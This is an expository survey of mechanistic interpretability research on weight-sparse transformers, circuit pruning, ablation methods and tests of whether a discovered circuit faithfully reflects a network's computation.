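After every training update, Gao and colleagues keep the largest entries of each weight matrix, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero. Suppose they keep two of a matrix's four weights. If the weights are 0.50, 0.02, 0 and 0, and an update changes them to 0.49, 0.01, 0.03 and 0, they keep the third weight and set the second to zero. A removed connection can therefore return, but only if a single update makes its weight large enough to be among those kept. Unlike an L1 penalty, this rule fixes the exact number of non-zero weights.

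Training starts with a dense network, and the permitted share of non-zero weights usually falls steadily over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights end up non-zero, counting those in the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. The main exception to this sparsity is a dense table of which token tends to follow which. The model adds this table directly to its output scores, so the sparse weights don't have to store the same information.

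The models also have mildly sparse activations. At each type of node, the network keeps the quarter of activations that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. This gave a better balance between performance and circuit size than weight sparsity alone, but much sparser activations made the balance worse.

According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the big advantage of sparse weights is that they are a simple way to guarantee sparse interactions without interference weights. They also allow a network to be wider without adding connections. If 1,000 neurons share 10,000 non-zero incoming weights, each has ten on average. With 2,000 neurons and the same number of non-zero weights, each has five, and the network has more room to give each concept its own neuron.

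### Twenty tasks and a learned mask

To measure how easily they could isolate circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, it has to close a string with the right quotation mark. In another, it has to choose between ".add" and "+=" depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string. Others concern brackets, indentation, and whether a line opens a loop.

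For each task they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still does the job. Every node gets a trainable number between −1 and 1. The node stays on if its number is positive. Otherwise the search freezes it at its average activation over the training text. The search minimises

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

An on/off switch has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't adjust it directly. Gao and colleagues therefore compute gradients using the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Afterwards they adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct answer. They also rescale and shift the circuit's output scores, and tune the search separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time. Unlike Edge Pruning, the method removes nodes, and an edge disappears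 only when a node at one end does. The same nodes stay on for every example and token.

They used average activations because a search with corrupted inputs misses any node that responds the same way to both inputs in a pair. In the task with sets and strings, both inputs use the same variable name, so that search would miss the nodes that carry the name.

### Smaller circuits at a price

When the sparse and dense models had the same loss on ordinary code, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges. The sparse circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since freezing only their nodes severely damaged the model's performance.

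Part of the 16-fold difference comes from counting edges. If a search keeps ten channels and ten neurons that read from them, a dense matrix has 100 edges between them, while a sparse one may have only a dozen. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, avoided this problem by counting nodes. Drori trained two-layer models on simple English stories and compared three sparse models with a dense one. All three sparse models had smaller circuits for matching a pronoun to a name and for a simplified version of the names task. Only two had smaller circuits for telling questions from statements, and the difference was smaller. So the advantage is probably real, though smaller and less consistent than the edge counts suggest.

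Sparser weights make a model of fixed width worse at predicting code, but they also make its circuits smaller. Widening the model while holding the number of non-zero weights constant improves prediction and shrinks the circuits. Longer training also improves prediction but generally enlarges the circuits. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes this as a challenge.

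### How a sparse model closes a string

In the string-closing circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later attention head copies the type of mark to the end of the string. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the neurons read two channels of the residual stream, one for single marks and one for double. In effect, the first neuron adds the channels, and the second subtracts one from the other.

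The head's query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to a quotation mark whatever the last token is. In a 20-token string where the opening mark has an attention score of 6 and every other token has a score of 0, the mark receives over 95% of the attention. The head therefore copies the mark's type to the last token with little mixed in from the other tokens.

Gao and colleagues tested the constant query beyond the string task by holding it fixed across the whole range of training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. However, not every node in the circuit had a single meaning on ordinary code.

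### Counting brackets, and predicting mistakes

Python lists are enclosed in square brackets, so a nested list may need two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues found that one of their models determines whether to output one or two by computing an average. An attention head in an early layer detects opening brackets and spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, so its output is the share of those tokens that are opening brackets. A later head turns this share into a yes-or-no decision. Its attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the tokens for attention, makes it respond only when the share is high enough.

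This mechanism should fail in predictable ways. Suppose the model closes two brackets when opening brackets make up more than 0.075 of the tokens, and one bracket otherwise. It correctly closes both brackets in a nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens (a share of 0.10), and one in a flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens (0.05). But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its share also falls to 0.05, so the model should close only one bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake, with the model closing two brackets instead of one.

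Gao and colleagues observed both errors in the full model, with no nodes removed. Errors on long lists also increased as the averaged signal fell. These results are stronger evidence for the explanation than a good score for the pruned circuit, because the explanation predicted mistakes on inputs that were not used to find it.

Dense models of similar ability also made more mistakes on long lists. They may use the same kind of average, but a different mechanism that weakens with distance could fail on the same inputs, so the shared error doesn't show which mechanism they use.

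The final description of the bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the researchers had to simplify it by hand. They removed parts that seemed redundant and strengthened two of the remaining signals to compensate. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the attention channels and neurons left out of the description have another 1,217. This circuit would be much harder to find by following the weights alone than the string-closing circuit, whose central components have 41 edges.

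A third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type. When the variable appears again, a later head finds that token by matching the name and copies the type from it. Gao and colleagues are less sure of the details of this circuit. They chose all three circuits for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each, so these are favourable examples.

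### Bridges to a dense model

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain an existing dense model. To try this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one and placed a "bridge" before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that translates sparse activations back into dense ones.

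Training penalises translation errors at every bridge. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through. The four-layer models in the experiments have eight attention and MLP layers in total, so there are 256 ways to choose the dense or sparse version of each layer. Training covers only a few of them because each hybrid switches only once.

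To test a bridge, the researchers picked a channel in the sparse model and measured its activation c on a prompt and c′ on a contrasting prompt. They then changed the dense model's activations by

α(c′ − c)d

where d is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel and α is a strength between 0 and 1. One channel encoded the type of quotation mark. Moving it from double towards single made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. Another channel encoded whether a line should end in a colon. Changing it made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", where a new line belongs, but the effect was weaker.

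These results show that the bridge can find directions that influence the dense model in the expected way. They don't show that the dense model calculates the type of quotation mark with two neurons or copies it with one head. The researchers chose both channels by hand and describe the results as preliminary. Comparing the dense model's activations on the two prompts might have revealed similar directions without a sparse model.

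Sparse and dense models also tend to predict the same tokens well or badly. Their losses on individual tokens correlate about as well as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is weak evidence that sparse and dense models have similar circuits, because some tokens are easier to predict by any method.

### What a single weight is for

If a sparse network has separate mechanisms, we might be able to explain its weights one at a time, without choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe the inputs on which removing a given weight changes the model's predictions.

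For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded how much the prediction changed at every token. They then showed a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, the passages where the change was largest. Gemini wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, then everywhere except where it didn't:

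recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_not − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

Here L₀ is the normal loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, L_rule is the loss with the weight present only where the rule applies, and L_not is the loss with the weight present only where it doesn't. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted a weight as interpretable if its best rule had a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and applied to at most half of all tokens. Without the last condition, a rule that always applied would have a perfect recovery and inverse while explaining nothing.

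Removing one weight in the code model raised the loss by 0.00042. The "import" or "from" rule for this weight had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%, so the weight seems to matter only at those two words.

The models tested were the code model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text. The table gives the percentage of sampled non-zero MLP weights that passed. The last column includes only weights with a reliably high average score across ten new samples of text.

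| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The study's abstract gives the share of interpretable weights in sparse models as 12 to 31%, which doesn't match any of these columns. The two Drori models are the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories, and the sparse one scored higher, 9.6% to 1.5%. The code model's higher score may be partly due to its subject matter, since rules about individual tokens suit code better than prose.

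Another reason for the gap is that single weights in dense models usually have very small effects, and the smaller the effect, the more a rule's score depends on noise. In Pythia-70m, removing any one of the sampled weights changed the loss by less than 0.0001. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least that much passed the strictest test. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

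Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Most rules look up a single token, and the method can't express conditions such as being inside an open string. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but that count includes the zeros, which make up at least 98% of the weights. On the strictest test, at least 85% of the non-zero weights remain unexplained.

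### Can pruning create a circuit?

Drori mainly worries that the pruning method can produce a circuit that the original model doesn't use. To test this, Drori changed the pronoun task so that the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The model had no reason to learn this rule. Yet pruning found about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. Reaching a similar loss on the real task took about 10 nodes.

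Pruning can do this because removing nodes changes what the others do. Suppose one neuron raises the score of "is" after male names and another lowers it by the same amount, so they cancel out in the full model. If the mask removes only the second, the remaining network appears to have a mechanism for predicting "is" after male names.

Drori found similar changes in circuits for real tasks. In one circuit, a node that was positive on male names in the original model became negative on female names after pruning. In another, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the channels it kept were active almost only on names, so the head didn't have to attend specifically to the name. Anyone who studied only the pruned model would have missed that the head does so in the original.

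The simplified names task gave the clearest test. In prompts such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned on sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model scored 89% on these sentences and 81% when both names had the same gender, so it couldn't have relied on the opposite-gender rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random settings, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences, which means they had used the opposite-gender rule even though the full model doesn't.

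Normalisation may contribute to the problem. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step scales it back up, which exaggerates the effect of the few nodes that remain. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. Their performance on same-gender sentences improved in one model but got worse in another.

Drori points out that these results are evidence about the pruning method more than about sparse training. Drori also replaced removed activations with zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might be more faithful, but then even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The string and bracket circuits have better support because Gao and colleagues also ran tests on the unpruned models. Their average over 20 tasks is less well supported, because pruning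 can produce a small circuit with a low loss by accident.

Yan and colleagues trained a sparse model the size of GPT-2 small on ordinary text, with mixed results. On two tasks, its circuits were about as good as those from their own method, Sparse Weight Decomposition. On the names task and a task about Python documentation, removing the selected nodes hardly reduced performance or even improved it, so those circuits were not necessary. This may be because the model had other components that could do the same job, or because it had not learned the tasks well. They tested only one such model, and its training run was fairly short.

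### The cost of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors handle the sparse model inefficiently, even though only 1 in 1,000 of its weights is non-zero, because they are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its units for dense matrix multiplication, but only about 60 trillion on the units that could handle scattered weights. Training also calculates updates for all the weights, including those it then sets back to zero.

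Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and to use their circuits as a guide to what to look for in larger dense models. Another option is to train a bridged sparse model on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, instead of on everything the dense model can do.

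Sparse activations may be an alternative that needs less compute. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with dense weights but only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active at a time. To test whether a neuron had a clear meaning, one language model described it and then used the description to predict which passages would activate it. Accuracy was 87%, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. They also looked for circuits behind 15 individual predictions. In 14 cases, 50 or fewer neurons preserved at least 95% of the probability of the chosen word, and the median was 12 neurons.

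These circuits are less complete than the string-closing circuit. Each explains one prediction on one prompt, leaves the attention layers intact, and consists of neurons with 512 weights each. Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. If ordinary dense models combine features similarly, a circuit from a sparse model could correctly describe a dense model's computation without matching any particular set of its neurons.

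## How can one tell whether a subgraph is the circuit the network uses?

Many of Drori's pruned circuits chose the right pronoun by a rule that the full model doesn't follow, so a subgraph can do a task without being the circuit the network uses. Researchers have proposed stricter tests, but several different subgraphs can pass them, and whether a given subgraph passes can depend on how the researcher ablates the rest of the network.

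### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for their circuit in GPT-2 small. Let M be the full network and C the candidate circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when every node outside C is ablated, and F(M \ K) is the average logit difference when only the nodes in a set K are ablated.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of nodes in C.
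- Minimality: for every node v in C, there is a set K of other nodes in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

A faithful circuit is sufficient for the task, and it is also necessary if F(M \ C) is low. Neither property implies the other. In the earlier min(1, a + b) example, where ablation changes a and b from 1 to 0, either unit is sufficient but neither is necessary:

| Candidate | Output with only the candidate running | Output with only the candidate ablated |
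|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 0 |

The completeness test detects the missing backup. If K is {a}, removing K from the circuit consisting of a alone makes it output 0, while the full network without K still outputs 1. The circuit containing both a and b passes this test and Wang and colleagues' minimality test, because a matters once b is gone. But many automated methods look only for a small faithful subgraph and, like ACDC, would return one unit without the other. In *Circuit Compositions*, for example, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) train a mask to be faithful and small, but not to be complete.

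Fully checking the completeness of a 26-head circuit would mean testing about 67 million sets of heads. Wang and colleagues tested random sets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps between the circuit and the model. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference, so their circuit is incomplete by their own definition.

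They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that work against the correct answer. It scored better on faithfulness, since its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their main circuit's was within 0.46. But removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was less complete, so a circuit can score better on faithfulness and still be a worse explanation of the network.

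Faithfulness also depends on which outputs the researcher scores. Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer to edit strings and looked for a circuit for each operation. "Copy" repeats the input, and "echo" repeats it and then adds the last symbol once more. On the echo task, the copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.74 out of 1 averaged over all output positions, yet it never produced a fully correct answer. The two tasks' outputs differ only at the end, so the average mostly covered positions where copying is correct.

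### When later layers compensate

Both units in the min(1, a + b) network are always active, but a backup unit can also stay inactive until another unit fails. Suppose a = s, b = ReLU(s − a), and the network outputs a + b. When s is positive, b is normally 0 and the output comes entirely from a. If a researcher sets a to zero, b rises to s and the output doesn't change. If the researcher also holds b at its normal value of 0, the output drops to 0, which reveals a's contribution.

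Whether b belongs in the circuit depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. It plays no part in how the network normally reaches its answer, but we can't predict the effect of damage without it. Completeness requires including b, so Wang and colleagues included eight backup heads in their circuit. Not all of these heads act only when another head fails. Before the ablation, four already behaved much like the name movers, two copied both names equally, one attended more to the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

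Normalisation can also compensate for a removed head, even if no backup head takes over. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the residual stream in the direction of the correct name, and the rest of the network adds 3 in a perpendicular direction. The stream has length 5, so after scaling to length 1 its component towards the name is 0.8. Removing one of the heads shortens the stream, and the scaled component becomes 0.55. The signal falls by only 31%, although the head supplied half of it.

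### How the ablation changes the circuit

A small example gives a different circuit for each of the three common kinds of ablation. Let the output be

v + (u − 5) + (w² − 1)

where v is 1 or −1 depending on the correct answer, u is always 5, and w is 1 or −1 at random. The normal output is v, since the two brackets are always zero. The table gives the output after ablating each unit.

| Unit ablated | Set to zero | Set to its mean | Taken from another input |
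|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0 | 1 or −1, often wrong |
| u | v − 5 | v | v |
| w | v − 1 | v − 1 | v |

With zero ablation, all three units belong to the circuit. Mean ablation excludes u because its mean is its usual value. Resample ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another input, leaves only v. Zero ablation removes everything a unit supplies, including constants that later units rely on. Mean ablation preserves constants but can create a value that never occurs, such as w = 0. Resample ablation uses only values that occur on real inputs, but it can combine them in ways that no real input would.

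In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the same problem explained ACDC's poor results with corrupted activations on compiled transformers. One edge in a "correct" circuit carried only the positions of the tokens. These are the same for every input, so resampling doesn't change what the edge carries, and a search that uses resampling can remove the edge without affecting the output. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the edges that matter under resampling, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

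They then re-evaluated the names circuit. The original score of 87% came from ablating nodes at particular tokens with mean values. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% when they kept to the circuit's own token positions. Resampled values gave lower scores than mean values, though the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. No two of the seven earlier circuit studies they reviewed had used the same combination of choices.

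The score also depends on whether one averages the logit differences before calculating the percentage recovered, or calculates a percentage for each sentence and averages those. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. But it recovers 75% on the first sentence and 200% on the second, for an average of 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages substantially raised the score of the names circuit. Scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. An average near 100% may therefore come from errors that cancel out.

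Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the task's definition. They say a researcher who wants to include the part of the model that decides to output a name should use zero ablation, while one who wants only the choice between names should use mean ablation. This is a reasonable guide, but a unit may seem important under zero ablation only because zero is far from its normal values.

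### Statistical tests against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned criteria like these into statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the examples (between 40% and 60% in their experiments) and lower on the rest.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the remaining network's score on an example should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
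- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied these to two circuits in compiled transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones: the names circuit and the circuits for induction, Python documentation, and choosing a later year (greater-than).

| Test | Compiled circuits (2) | Induction | Python documentation | Names | Greater-than |
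|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |

The names and greater-than circuits, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the names circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

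The strict tests also have weaknesses. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full network, not by how much. A circuit that scores 5 higher on half of the examples and 5 lower on the other half would pass, while one that always scores 0.01 lower would fail. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data show a problem, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these two tests miss a real difference.

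Two more flexible tests compare the candidate with 100 random circuits. At the settings used, a candidate passes if it beats at least 96 of them. The names and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with as many as 90% of the model's edges. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a random circuit of that size usually misses something important. If each edge had a 90% chance of being included, a random circuit would contain all the edges of a given 50-edge circuit only about 0.5% of the time.

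The other flexible test compares the damage from removing the candidate with the damage from removing a random circuit. All four circuits passed when the random ones came from the rest of the model. But when Shi and colleagues ablated with corrupted activations, removing the names or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This didn't happen when they used zeros. One possible reason for the greater damage is that replacing every signal gives the model's ordinary output on the corrupted sentence, while replacing only some creates a mixture that doesn't normally occur in the model. Damage from ablation is therefore poor evidence by itself. Xu's three measures of damage could also disagree about the same group of heads.

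### Several circuits can pass every test

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network to distinguish grades of minimality. It has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂

v₆ = 0

The network combines all six with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Identical components cancel in pairs, so the output is x₂.

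Testing components one at a time isn't enough to show that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. Removing any single component from the subgraph {v₁, v₂, v₃} breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which gives the right answer on its own. Hadad and colleagues call such a circuit locally minimal. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, meaning that no component or group of components can be removed from it, but the smallest circuit is {v₁}.

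The same network also shows that a circuit need not be unique. Of its 64 possible subgraphs, 16 always output x₂, and five of those are subset-minimal: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Each of the five is sufficient, and each is necessary because setting its components to zero makes the network output 0 whatever the inputs. All five are also complete by Wang and colleagues' definition, because the components outside the circuit always cancel, however much of the circuit is missing. So five different circuits, some with no component in common, pass all these tests.

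*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) suggests that identifying the circuit a network uses may be the greatest challenge in circuit discovery, because different analyses of one behaviour in a language model can produce distinct circuits. Interpreting a circuit adds ambiguity, since in small networks several algorithms can match the internal activity perfectly, and one algorithm can match several parts of the activity space equally well.

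### What a search can guarantee

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so it has far too many subgraphs to check one by one. A cleverer search might avoid checking most of them. However, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) reports proofs that explaining a system through its circuits is computationally hard even without the other obstacles the paper considers, and that it remains hard when approximate solutions are allowed. These results concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may be easier, but we shouldn't expect a fast method that always finds the best circuit.

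Weaker goals take much less computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) introduced the quasi-minimal circuit, which only has to contain at least one component whose removal breaks it. To find one, a researcher can list the edges and imagine removing them one after another. The full network is faithful and the empty one is not, so faithfulness must fail somewhere along the list. Repeatedly halving the list finds a point where it fails in about 15 tests for GPT-2 small. Finding a locally minimal circuit could take hundreds of millions of tests in the worst case.

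Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass through the components finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. This condition may not hold: in the names circuit, some heads make the correct answer less likely, and Shi and colleagues found that removing edges sometimes raised faithfulness and sometimes lowered it.

Their other guarantee concerns inputs that nobody has tested. They require the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the network's for every input z near the sampled ones:

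‖f_C(z) − f_M(z)‖ ≤ δ

One way to test a circuit is to check that its output, f_C, never differs from the network's output, f_M, by more than a tolerance δ. To do this, one joins the circuit and the network into a larger network with a shared input and gives it to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the difference always stays within δ. A similar check covers every value that the ablated units could take over a range of inputs.

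The experiments used small image classifiers, with neurons or filters as components. Circuits that passed on sampled images stayed within the tolerance throughout the surrounding region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Certified circuits always did, and needed at most about three extra components on average, but finding them took longer. On CIFAR-10, the search took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second. Current verifiers can't handle large language models, and it is less clear what counts as a small change to a sentence than to an image's pixel values. Certification also doesn't show that a circuit is unique, since all five circuits in the XOR network match it on every possible input.

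### Does there have to be one right circuit?

When several circuits could account for the same behavior, some researchers accept each one that predicts what the network will do and how it will respond to interventions. They treat a circuit as a model of the network, and more than one model can be useful. Other researchers want an explanation to identify the one mechanism the network uses, because they doubt that several incompatible accounts amount to understanding. They would add stricter criteria until only one circuit remained.

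The disagreement narrows once researchers specify which interventions the circuit has to predict. In the XOR network, the circuit {v₁} implies that v₂ doesn't matter, but setting v₂ to zero changes the output from x₂ to x₁ XOR x₂. If the circuit and network must agree after the ablation of any set of components, including those outside the circuit, then only v₆ can be left out. The smallest acceptable circuit is then unique. It is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, which includes the components that cancel.

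Nearly every unit in a dense network has some effect, so a circuit that had to explain every effect would include almost the whole network. A practical circuit should only have to explain effects above a certain size and predict the results of certain interventions. These limits depend on what the circuit will be used for. Removing a behaviour requires knowing about backup components, which can take over when others are removed, but predicting mistakes on ordinary inputs may not.

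### What to report about a circuit

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their ablations precisely and to consider which task the circuit has to perform. Together with the other results, this suggests that a careful report of a circuit should give:

- the behaviour, the inputs, the output measure, and what counts as a node or edge
- the ablation used for the search and for the evaluation, including the source of any average or corrupted activations and the token positions involved, with results for at least one alternative
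- the circuit's score when it runs alone, the network's score without it, and the effect of removing parts of the circuit from both
- the spread of scores over individual examples, as well as the average
- results for random circuits of the same size, drawn from the same layers
- how much the circuit changes when the search uses a different random seed or sample of inputs
- at least one prediction about the unpruned network on inputs that played no part in the search
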